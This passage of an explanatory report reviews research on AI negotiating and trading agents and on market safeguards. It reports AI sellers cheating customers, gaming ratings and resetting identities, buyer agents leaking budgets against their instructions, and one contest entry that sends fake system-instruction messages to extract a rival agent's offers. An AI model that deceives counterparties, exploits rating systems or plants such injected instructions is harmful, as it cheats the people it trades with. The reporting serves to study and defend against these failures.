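Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Even if 70% of people in general would prefer the Opus results, a test with 28 people would miss that preference about half the time, so this split doesn't show that people were indifferent.

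An individual would struggle to notice the gap because it is small relative to the chance variation in prices. Anthropic's figures imply that the price difference between two sales of the same item had a standard deviation of about $9. For someone who sells three items, chance alone would typically move the average difference by about $5, which is more than the $3.64 advantage from using Opus. A seller would need about 50 items, each sold once by each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Outside an experiment, the seller also never learns what price the other model would have got.

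### Larger gains and larger shares

Project Deal measured prices, which move money from one side to the other, so it couldn't show whether stronger agents also make better deals possible. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both how agents divide the gains from a deal and whether stronger agents increase those gains, in more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models. Agents divided up items they valued differently in one game, negotiated a treaty in another, and decided which shared projects to fund in the third. The researchers ranked the models by their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

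More capable agents raised the total gain but also took more from weaker agents. To measure the second effect, the researchers used the Nash bargaining solution as the standard for a fair result in the first two games. This solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

Suppose two agents have to divide three items, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

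| | Camera | Tent | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the stronger agent | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Value to the weaker agent | $20 | $40 | $40 |

If the stronger agent takes the camera and the weaker one takes the rest, they gain $60 and $80 respectively. The product of these gains is 4,800, higher than for any other division, so this is the fair result. If the stronger agent also gets the stove, it gains $80 and the weaker agent gains $40. The stronger agent then has $20 more than its fair share, and the total gain falls from $140 to $120.

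The weaker side may still do better against a stronger negotiator than against a poor one. Two poor negotiators might misread each other and give the tent and stove to the first agent and the camera to the second, for gains of $40 and $20. The second agent would gain more against the stronger counterparty, $40 instead of $20. But if it could have reached the fair division with an equal, it loses $40 by facing the stronger agent. This is why Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off.

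The standard for the shared projects was Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to its benefit. If a $90 footbridge is worth $100 to one agent and $50 to another, they should pay $60 and $30. If the first agent negotiates its payment down to $45, the second pays $15 more than its share.

Stronger agents began to exploit weaker ones at a point within the range of current leading models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also found that giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably improve its results, and that a more capable model didn't always do better than a less capable one when their interests conflicted sharply.

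The results for the treaty game are less settled. The Princeton thesis behind the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), lists it as one of the two games with the strongest signs of exploitation, but the conference version describes it as the game most robust to differences in capability. Both versions report clear exploitation in the division of items.

Earlier work found similar results. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that some leading models consistently dominated weaker ones across several negotiation games. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a market for electronics, vehicles and homes, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three smaller or older models as the weak ones. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower, and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more.

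These are percentages of the price, so the percentage effect on a seller's profit is much larger. If a house cost its seller $400,000 and would normally sell for $500,000, a price cut of 7% removes 35% of the profit. The estimates come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the most expensive items dominate the averages.

### When the provider matters more than the ranking

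Liang and Xu found that more capable models created more value in their supply-chain negotiations but did not always claim more of it. They sorted nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three classes. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the best class achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, the middle class 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%, before any cost of delay.

When both models came from the same company, the stronger one also took a larger share. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller held out longer before agreeing.

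The ranking did not hold between companies. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus when the three companies' best models bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best of the buyers against every seller and the worst of the sellers against every buyer, so no single measure of capability can explain its results. When selling, it mostly made passive counteroffers a little above cost, whereas Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus.

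Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest in both roles because it averaged 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. But those averages leave out each model's games against itself, so Gemini's buyer average includes games against the soft Qwen seller and Qwen's does not. A principal comparing two buying agents should test both against the same sellers.

Each company's smaller models mostly bargained like its larger ones. In games between copies of the same model, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu can't tell which part of the companies' training caused this. The companies ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language isn't the main cause.

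Patience had a larger effect than either the company or the class of model. Both agents' prompts included how quickly a deal would lose value for each side. A deal made one round later is worth 90% as much to a side with a patience of 0.9, and 40% as much to a side with a patience of 0.4. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when they had a patience of 0.9 and sellers had 0.4, and 40% when the values were reversed. In theory, they should have got 91% and 13%.

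Liang and Xu found that buyer type, opening side, patience and model class together explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. Two negotiations with identical settings could still end very differently.

A principal can also choose how patient its agent is. A firm that loses little by waiting could tell its agent that it loses a lot, or the reverse. When the principal lost little by waiting, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated the true loss. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than the principal really was. These results give no general rule for buyers, who would have to test the setting with their own model. In these tests, each agent was also told the other's patience, which a real counterparty would normally keep private.

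### Losses that don't require a clever opponent

The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money in 19.2% of their negotiations. These were games between copies of the same model, so a stronger opponent can't have caused the losses. Most came from assuming that sales would equal average demand. Suppose a shop can sell an item for $60, and demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10. Its agent agrees to pay $2,200 for 40 units, expecting to sell them all for $2,400. But some units go unsold when demand is below 40, and the shop can't make up for this when demand is higher because it has only 40 to sell. It sells 36 on average, for $2,160, so it loses about $40 instead of making $200.

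Overestimating revenue in this way accounted for 79% of the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu classified. In the other 21%, the seller agreed to a payment below its own cost.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accounted for nearly all of the loss-making contracts, agreeing to them in 36% and 20% of their negotiations, respectively. They were the only models in the study that didn't reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest class, does reason first, and it agreed to loss-making contracts in 2.9% of its negotiations. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the oldest models, so their age may explain part of the difference.

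When the best models bargained with other companies' models instead of copies of themselves, one side lost money in three of 1,440 deals. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers in their consumer market sometimes exceeded their budgets, even though the prompts told them to refuse any price above budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Stronger models did so less often, but even OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator in the study, exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases.

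Some buyers paid more than the listed price. Typically the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent answered, despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless it had to. The seller then raised its price to match. Even agents that kept a large budget private tended to accept the first price below it instead of bargaining further.

### How the findings fit together

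Project Deal seems to show that a better model gets a better price, while Liang and Xu found that the provider can matter more. These results are compatible because Anthropic compared two models from the same company, and Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models came out ahead. The scaling study found an upward trend across more than 30 models, which can hold even with exceptions as large as Qwen3-Max.

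The studies also measured different things. A principal's gain depends on how much surplus the two agents create and what share of it the principal's agent claims. A more capable counterparty increases the surplus but reduces that share.

Liang and Xu's figures suggest that a weak agent stands to lose more than it gains from facing a skilled counterparty. Suppose two weak agents realise $91 of a possible $100 and split it evenly, so that the buyer gains $45.50. If a stronger seller helps raise the total to $99, a drop of 4 percentage points in the buyer's share, to 46%, cancels the benefit of the larger total. In Liang and Xu's tests, swapping which of two models bought and which sold moved the buyer's share by between 7 and 18 points.

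That comparison assumes that both sides at least make money. Loss-making contracts almost disappear once a model is good enough to calculate its own profit, so replacing a very weak agent can prevent many of them. A profit check in ordinary code can also do this. Replacing an already competent agent with a better one mainly affects the size of its share.

### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their owners had asked for about $26 more, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two models, because there were only 69 participants and they chose their own instructions.

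*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found that instructions do matter. In a competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, rental contracts and job offers. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and self-interest.

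Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

A principal therefore has to include failed negotiations when comparing agents. Suppose a firm agent gains $55 per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations, while a friendly one gains $40 and closes 90%. The firm agent averages $33 per negotiation and the friendly one $36, so a principal who looked only at completed deals would pick the wrong agent.

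An agent can also be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0," which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An entry designed to be ruthless struggled because other agents kept walking away from it.

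Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. The competition also doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, since people who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways.

Another successful entry gained an information advantage by sending messages that looked like system instructions. It asked the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many people would recognize this trick, but a language model trained to follow instructions may comply. An agent with ordinary bargaining skill can therefore beat a more sophisticated one that can't tell its principal's instructions from a counterparty's message.

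### A small model trained to sell

Specialised training can also change the usual ranking. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, far smaller than the largest models. The seller offered three similar products to three buyers, each of whom would buy at most one. It could send only seven messages in total, so it had to decide whom to talk to as well as what to charge.

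The researchers rewarded the model according to the share it captured of the margin between cost and list price, and penalised it for breaking rules, such as quoting a price below cost. In one negotiation, a video recorder had a list price of $170 and cost the seller $56, for a margin of $114. The trained seller closed at $140, which captured 74% of the margin. The buyer paid only $7.60 less than its maximum of $147.60.

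| Seller | Share of total margin captured | Items sold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 42.5% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.2% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 before training | 18.4% | 66.2% |

The trained seller made fewer sales but earned more from each. It captured about 66% of an average item's margin per sale, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4 (the first column divided by the second).

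Tougher haggling was only part of the reason. The trained model also sold the item to the buyer who valued it most in 69% of its sales, compared with 56% for GPT-5.4. Better matching can increase the total surplus as well as the seller's share of it.

The sellers all bargained with the same AI buyers, never with each other. These buyers were also versions of Qwen3, and only the trained seller had practised on them. The researchers then changed the number of buyers, the products and the buyers' valuations, and report that the learned strategies still worked well. But the buyers in those tests came from the same training run as the original ones, so it is still unknown how this seller would do against a customer's agent built on a different model.

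A buyer's agent can't judge how dangerous a counterparty is by its size or general reputation. A shop has good reason to train its agent on thousands of sales of its own products, while a customer's general-purpose assistant may be buying that kind of product for the first time.

### How a principal could find out

Asking users whether they are satisfied won't reveal a weak agent, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal show. A firm that makes many similar purchases can divide them at random between two agents and compare the prices. It should also count failed negotiations and compare only similar deals, because an agent that happens to get the easier suppliers will look better than it is.

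The number of purchases needed depends on how small a gap the firm wants to detect. Based on Project Deal's prices, detecting a gap of $3.64 would take about 50 matched pairs, and detecting half that gap would take about 200. A large buyer could collect that many in days, but a household would have to rely on a marketplace or consumer group that pools results from many users.

In a simulated negotiation, unlike a real one, the tester sets both sides' limits and can easily calculate how much of the surplus the agent claimed. Liang and Xu recommend testing the specific pairing of models that a firm expects to use, since results from games between copies of the same model don't carry over. A firm that doesn't know what its suppliers use should test its agent against several companies' models, in each role the agent will play. Including an opponent trained to make a profit would show how the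 agent copes with a counterparty less lenient than a general-purpose model.

Public benchmarks can provide an outside comparison. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from a business school's negotiation course and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students. A good score on such a benchmark rules out some kinds of weakness, but it is limited evidence of how the agent would do against a seller that specialises in one type of product.

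The principal can also test its agent without a second agent. For an item with a list price of $300, it could tell the agent at random that the budget is either $320 or $400. The budget shouldn't affect the price the agent pays. If the agent pays more on average with the larger budget, it is either revealing the budget or settling too early, and the principal can search its messages for the figure to find out which. Both budgets need to be above the list price, because a budget below it would force the agent to get a discount or walk away. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' market, the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, though this was partly because buyers with small budgets couldn't accept the higher prices.

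## Market rules that protect less-informed buyers

A buyer's agent can bid low, pay for an inspection or walk away, but a marketplace can reduce what a seller gains by cheating. It can make sellers liable for bad goods, let buyers verify what they received, publish sellers' records, or require sellers to disclose test results. These rules work only if someone discovers the cheating in time to act on it.

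### A guarantee that only good sellers will offer

In the laptop example, a sound laptop is worth $600 to the student and $450 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth $200 to the student and $100 to its owner. At a price of $525 with no guarantee, the owner of a sound laptop gains $75 and the owner of a faulty one gains $425.

Suppose sellers must now pay the student $500 if the main board is faulty, and she keeps the laptop. The owner of a faulty laptop would end up with $25 for something he values at $100, so he won't sell. The owner of a sound one still gains $75 by selling. The student can infer that any laptop offered at $525 is sound.

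The $400 refund in the earlier version of this example protected the student, but faulty laptops would still have reached the market because their owners would have kept $125 after paying the refund. That may not be a defect, since even a faulty laptop is worth $100 more to the student than to its owner.

A guarantee should pay out for faulty laptops and not for sound ones. Let *d* be the chance that a faulty laptop leads to a refund, and *f* the chance that a sound one does because the student is mistaken or lying. With a refund of *R*, owners of faulty laptops won't sell if *dR* is more than $425, and owners of sound ones will if *fR* is no more than $75. For a $500 refund, *d* must be more than 85% and *f* no more than 15%. Doubling the refund lowers these limits to 42.5% and 7.5%. Whatever the refund, a faulty laptop must be at least 5.7 times as likely to lead to one as a sound laptop,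 or the guarantee can't keep out the faulty laptops without also keeping out the sound ones. Because the student has a reason to make false claims, someone independent has to check them. The seller must also have money that the marketplace can collect.

Liability can also lead sellers to leave problems unrepaired. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) model a repairer who is liable for the result and whose cost of fixing a major problem may be high or low, and they find that some major problems go unrepaired. If customers can also verify which repair they got, the waste instead comes from major repairs sometimes being done on minor problems.

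### When the seller also decides what the buyer needs

Someone who buys a laptop will eventually learn whether it works, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new part. Economists call services like this repair credence goods. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested 16 combinations of rules and market conditions on 936 people. They found that liability made a crucial difference to efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation had little.

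Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.1 on both sides. Each market had four experts and four customers. A customer's problem was equally likely to be large or small, and only the experts could tell which. Solving it was worth $10 to the customer. A small treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while a large one cost $6 and solved either kind. Experts posted a price for each treatment, and each customer either chose an expert or received $1.60 for staying out.

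With no rule, a selfish expert always gives the small treatment and charges the higher price. This treatment solves the problem half the time, so it is worth $5 to the customer. In theory, competition brings the price down to $3, and the market creates $12 a round out of a possible $24.

A liability rule requires the expert to solve the buyer's problem. He can still charge for a large treatment after giving a small one, but competition should bring the higher price down to $5, and the market creates the full $24.

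Under verifiability, the expert can charge only for the treatment he gave, but he may still give the wrong one. Customers therefore have to compare his profit on each treatment. If the small treatment costs him $2 and the large one $6, then at prices of $3 and $7 he earns $1 on either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At $4 and $7, he earns $2 on the small treatment and $1 on the large one, so customers should expect him to give the small one every time.

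In markets that lasted a single round, every GPT-5.1 customer bought under verifiability, even though they should have expected to gain more by staying out. Experts with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7 for the two treatments, which left customers an expected gain of $1, compared with $1.60 for staying out. With no rule, the same kind of expert charged more and attracted no customers. Under liability, every customer entered the market, but experts charged about $8 for either treatment and so kept roughly $4 of the $6 average surplus.

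Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets without liability. In half of these markets, customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before but couldn't see how those experts had treated others. The table compares GPT-5.1 agents that had no stated objective with the people in the 2011 experiment.

| Rule | Traders | Customers who bought | Large problems undertreated | Price paid | Profit per expert | Profit per customer |
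|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People | 73% | 73% | $5.35 | $2.36 | $1.21 |
| None | GPT-5.1 | 77% | 100% | $4.66 | $2.04 | $1.61 |
| Reputation | People | 85% | 64% | $5.80 | $2.65 | $0.94 |
| Reputation | GPT-5.1 | 88% | 87% | $4.63 | $2.17 | $2.87 |
| Verifiability | People | 88% | 53% | $5.19 | $1.96 | $2.18 |
| Verifiability | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 100% | $2.70 | $0.69 | $1.33 |
| Both | People | 93% | 36% | $5.58 | $1.90 | $2.59 |
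| Both | GPT-5.1 | 99.5% | 99% | $2.89 | $0.87 | $2.91 |

Human experts cheated less when customers could verify the treatment, and even less when customers could also recognise the expert. AI experts undertreated almost every large problem under most of the rules, and their customers kept coming back once prices were low enough. AI customers also crowded towards the cheapest expert. With no rule, AI experts who had any customers averaged three, compared with 1.5 for human experts.

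The profit figures are weaker evidence than the rates of trade and cheating. The design specifies that half the problems are large. At that share, and given how often experts undertreated, total profit in the GPT-5.1 markets with reputation alone should have been about $13 a round. The reported profits add up to $20, so those markets probably had far fewer large problems. The rise in customers' profit from $1.61 to $2.87 may therefore have little to do with reputation. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise their own profit, reputation appeared to lower customers' profit from $2.50 to $0.87.

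The experts' instructions mattered more than either rule. In the market with no rule, experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer undertreated just 2% of large problems. Their customers earned $5.55 a round and the experts earned roughly nothing, so few sellers would choose that instruction for their own agents. A customer's agent also can't normally see the seller's instructions.

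### What a good record is worth to a cheat

A public record deters a seller from cheating if the seller would lose more from a bad record than it could gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies sellers that can abandon a damaged identity and start again. Suppose a well-rated seller earns $100 a week more than a newcomer, and that starting again would cost it $20 for a new identity and take eight weeks to build the same record. Cheating would then cost it about $820, so it cheats if it can take more than that at once.

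A good record also attracts larger orders, so the temptation to cheat grows along with the penalty. An agent that sells $30 chargers might never be able to take $820 by cheating, but one that customers trust with $2,000 orders can. The marketplace could require a $1,500 stake that a cheat forfeits, which would raise the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile to $2,320. But stakes also make honest selling more expensive, as Gatta and colleagues point out.

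Two standards have been proposed for agents that trade on the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 provides public registries of agents' identities and ratings, and ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. Neither ties an agent to a person a cheated customer could sue, and new identities remain cheap to create.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI sellers might game ratings. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a poor item as good earned $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one. In each round, the researchers asked every seller about five ways to exploit the rating system.

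| Opportunity | Sellers' answers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Drop a bad record and return under a new identity | 63% |
| Cheat at the start, before any ratings exist | 43% |
| Buy a good record with low prices, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
| Cheat during the delay before ratings appear | 16% |

These percentages measure whether the sellers were willing to exploit an opportunity more than whether they would do so unprompted, because each question described the opportunity and offered exploiting it as one of two answers. But the sellers also acted on some of these opportunities. In an average run, they reset their identities about 11 times and advertised 26% of their listed goods as better than they were. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which the negative feedback eBay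 sellers received rose 44% before they left the site.

The simulation doesn't test how well ratings discipline sellers. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A purely selfish seller would have cheated every time, so GPT-4o was more honest than its incentives required.

### One seller posing as many

Ratings can only work if buyers avoid badly rated sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest agent controlled three, six or nine of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the dishonest agent replaced that identity with a new one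 whose rating started at 0.8.

Even with these replacements, the fake sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers' ratings stayed close to 1. Buyers run by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only partly used this difference to avoid the fake sellers. The dishonest agent took less than 5% of revenue with three identities and 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers also became more reluctant, and bids fell from about ten a round to six, so the fraud reduced honest sellers' business too. Telling buyers to check each price and rating against the description cut the dishonest agent's share by about 30% when it had six identities.

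The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. It detected 92% of the fraudulent listings, compared with 88% before training, and bought from fraudulent sellers 11% of the time. But it bought from honest sellers only between 17% and 33% of the time during training.

The first two figures alone can't show that this buyer is careful, because a buyer that refused every offer would never buy from a fraudulent seller. During training, detection stayed above 87% and fraudulent purchases stayed below 13%, which suggests that declining a fraudulent listing counts as detecting it. The reward also favoured refusal, since 40% of it depended on detection and 30% on the buyer's gains.

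The buyer distinguished somewhat between honest and fake sellers, buying from honest ones 1.5 to 3 times as readily. It also had to refuse some cars, since it could see up to five a round and buy only one. If both purchase rates apply to each listing it saw, and seven of the twelve sellers were fake, then between 32% and 48% of its purchases were fraudulent, compared with 58% if it had bought at random. It seems to have protected itself mainly by buying little, and partly by choosing between sellers. A better test would compare its average gain per round with the zero it would earn by never buying.

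### Adding a stake to the ratings

Lei and colleagues also tested ratings combined with a voluntary guarantee. A seller could back a claim of good quality with $8, which the platform held in escrow until the sale was settled. A buyer who received a poor item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a seller who cheats earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. Once *p* exceeds one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns. The table shows the averages over five runs.

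| | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Good items sold as good | 216 | 365 |
| Poor items sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides gained, mainly because sellers made more good items. The 14 remaining false sales made $84 in profit, the full $6 each, which suggests that no cheat lost its stake. Unless the accounts leave out penalties, either the cheats sold without a guarantee or buyers didn't challenge them. A voluntary guarantee stops a determined cheat only if buyers refuse expensive goods without one, and these buyers bought everything.

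The effect of stakes also depended on what sellers read. After a message about higher platform fees, sellers made no false sales with stakes and 7 a run without. After a message about a price war, they made 8 a run with stakes and 10 without, too small a difference to mean much over five runs. The price-war message couldn't have changed their profits, because the platform fixed all prices. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which guarantees of this kind reduced cheating by AI sellers who faced human buyers.

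### Disclosure and certification

Sometimes a seller can prove an item's quality before the sale. Suppose equal numbers of laptops are worth $600, $400 and $200 to buyers, and a free diagnostic report shows each laptop's value. If nobody showed a report, buyers would pay up to $400, the average value. Owners of the $600 laptops would do better by showing theirs, and the remaining laptops would then be worth $300 on average. Owners of the $400 laptops would then show theirs too, so buyers can assume that any seller who doesn't show a report has a $200 laptop.

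This reasoning fails if sellers can choose which tests to show, or if buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers often disclose selectively or hide bad news in complex disclosures. Mandatory disclosure rules can help. For example, prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. But public report cards in health care also led some providers to be selective about which patients they treated.

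One experiment tested a partial label on 330 people, who each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Every good system had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because their test scores didn't carry over to new cases.

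The value of such a label depends on how many systems are bad. If three of the ten are bad, eight have a high label and seven of those are good. If nine are bad, four have a high label and only one of those is good. The label raised participants' scores by about 1.2 correct answers in ten when three systems were bad and by 0.8 when six were, but had no clear effect when nine were. It helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more often.

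When full disclosure identified the one good system with certainty, people still delegated only 58% of their decisions to it. Buyers can therefore miss much of the gain even when a certificate is accurate. AI buyers might not be as reluctant, but the experiment tested only people.

Certificates for AI services can also go out of date without warning. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes agents that hire other agents from public directories based on the skills those agents advertise. Testing an agent before hiring it is expensive, and its provider can later swap the underlying model without changing the advertisement. A certifier would therefore have to tie each certificate to a specific version of the service and keep testing the service without notice.

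## Limits to build into a trading or negotiating agent

Guarantees, ratings and certificates protect an agent only in markets that have them. A principal can also restrict its own agent in six steps, whatever the counterparty. Suppose a café wants its agent to buy a used espresso machine.

### 1. Name the source of the gain

The café first writes down why buying a machine should leave it better off. It would use a machine in good condition every day and values one at $3,000, while a dealer who is short of space would accept less. Writing down the reason helps the café rule out trades that can benefit it only if the other side has made a mistake.

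Requiring an agent to give a reason for each trade is a weak safeguard by itself, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any trade. A café, for example, can strengthen the safeguard by listing the reasons its agent may give, such as replacing equipment the café already uses. For an agent that trades for profit, the reason has to be a forecasting method with a record that the principal can check.

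### 2. Set the reservation price before any conversation

Suppose one in five machines that dealers sell at around this price needs a $1,000 repair. The average machine is then worth $2,800 to the café, so that is the café's limit. Because the café sets the limit before hearing the seller's opening price and sales talk, they can't influence it. But the limit is right only if the estimated fault rate is right. If two in five machines were faulty, the correct limit would be $2,600.

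A fixed limit is a problem when the agent learns reliable information during the negotiation. The agent should be willing to pay up to $3,000 if an independent technician finds the machine sound, but no more than $2,000 if the technician finds the fault. The café can decide in advance what evidence will change the limit and by how much, counting a technician's report but not the seller's assurances.

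### 3. Enforce the limit outside the model

Telling the agent its limit isn't enough. Liang and Xu told both sides to reject any contract that would lose them money, but the weakest models still accepted such contracts in about a fifth of their negotiations. A separate program that controls the payment can block any amount above the limit, whether the model miscalculated, ignored the instruction or gave in to the seller.

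The program has to work out the full cost of the exact contract the agent is about to sign. A $2,750 machine with a $150 delivery charge is over the café's limit. The program also has to check the units. In four of Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit instead of the total payment, which would make an expensive contract look cheap.

Buyers agreed to loss-making contracts in 5.1% of cases and sellers in 1.4%. Liang and Xu suggest this is partly because a seller's program only has to compare the payment with the seller's cost, while a buyer's has to estimate what the goods will bring in. A buyer's program with a bad sales forecast would make the same mistake every time.

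The check also doesn't prevent profitable contracts on poor terms. In Liang and Xu's main tests, the agents fell 4.6 percentage points short of the possible surplus. Loss-making contracts accounted for 0.6 points of this, failed negotiations for 1.1, and profitable contracts on poor terms for 2.9.

A model that knows the limit may reveal it. The café could tell the model to aim for $2,500 and give the $2,800 limit only to the program. The agent would then need a way to get approval for offers between the two figures, or it would miss some good deals.

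### 4. Cap the size of each trade and the total loss

When the café buys a single espresso machine, it can't lose more than it pays. An agent that trades repeatedly needs a cap on each trade, so that one well-informed counterparty can't take much. It also needs a cap on its total loss, because small losses add up.

Suppose an agent buys event contracts for 50 cents each, waits for each one to settle before buying the next, and stops for good if it is ever $5 down. If only 43% of the contracts pay $1, it will eventually reach that limit, after 71 purchases on average. If 57% pay, the agent should make money, but it still has a 6% chance of reaching the limit. A $2.50 limit would stop the losing agent after half as many purchases on average, but it would also stop the profitable one 24% of the time.

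This calculation assumes the outcomes are unrelated. Related bets can all lose at once, as Grok 4.20's did on Kalshi, so an agent also needs a cap on each group of related contracts. It should add up its trades with each counterparty, because an informed trader can get around a size limit by splitting one large order into many small ones.

### 5. Seek competing offers

A buying agent should stop asking for quotes when another quote would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose dealers' prices for equivalent machines are spread evenly between $2,000 and $3,000. One quote averages $2,500, the lower of two averages $2,333, and the lowest of three averages $2,250. The second quote therefore saves $167 on average, the third $83, and the fifth only $33.

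Even an agent that haggles badly can pick the lowest quote, which then becomes the most it should pay any other dealer.

The method works badly if the cheap machines are cheap because they are faulty, since the agent would then select the faulty ones. The agent should therefore ask every dealer for the same inspection or guarantee before comparing prices. Several quotes may also come from one seller using different names, as the dishonest agent did in the simulated used-car market.

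### 6. Review results against a benchmark

The café can compare what its agent paid with the prices of similar machines on the same day. It should also record the offers the agent refused, because purchases alone can't show whether the agent is too cautious. With event contracts, the outcome later shows whether each refused contract would have paid out. If the refused contracts would have made money on average after fees, the agent's limits are too tight.

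Good results can hide a difference in how agents behave. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small Llama models. In such an auction, a bidder does best by bidding its true value. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time. With one model its bid was always 90, but with the other it ranged from 75 to 100 and equaled 90 only once. A firm that switched from the first model to the second would see no difference until a rival's value came close to 90.

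A principal should retest the agent whenever its underlying model changes, and include a difficult opponent in the tests. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) found that a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models tested.

### What misjudged caution costs

How much an agent loses by being too cautious or not cautious enough depends on how many informed traders it meets. Suppose a dealer with no competitors trades a contract that is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. The dealer buys at 50 − *h* dollars and sells at 50 + *h* dollars. A share *m* of the traders who arrive know the outcome and trade whenever they can profit. Each of the others trades with probability 1 − *h*/50, so they all trade if *h* is 0 and none do if *h* is 50.

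The dealer gains *h* on average from an uninformed trader who accepts and loses 50 − *h* to an informed one. Its average profit per arrival is:

(1 − *m*)(1 − *h*/50)*h* − *m*(50 − *h*) = *h* − (1 − *m*)*h*²/50 − 50*m*

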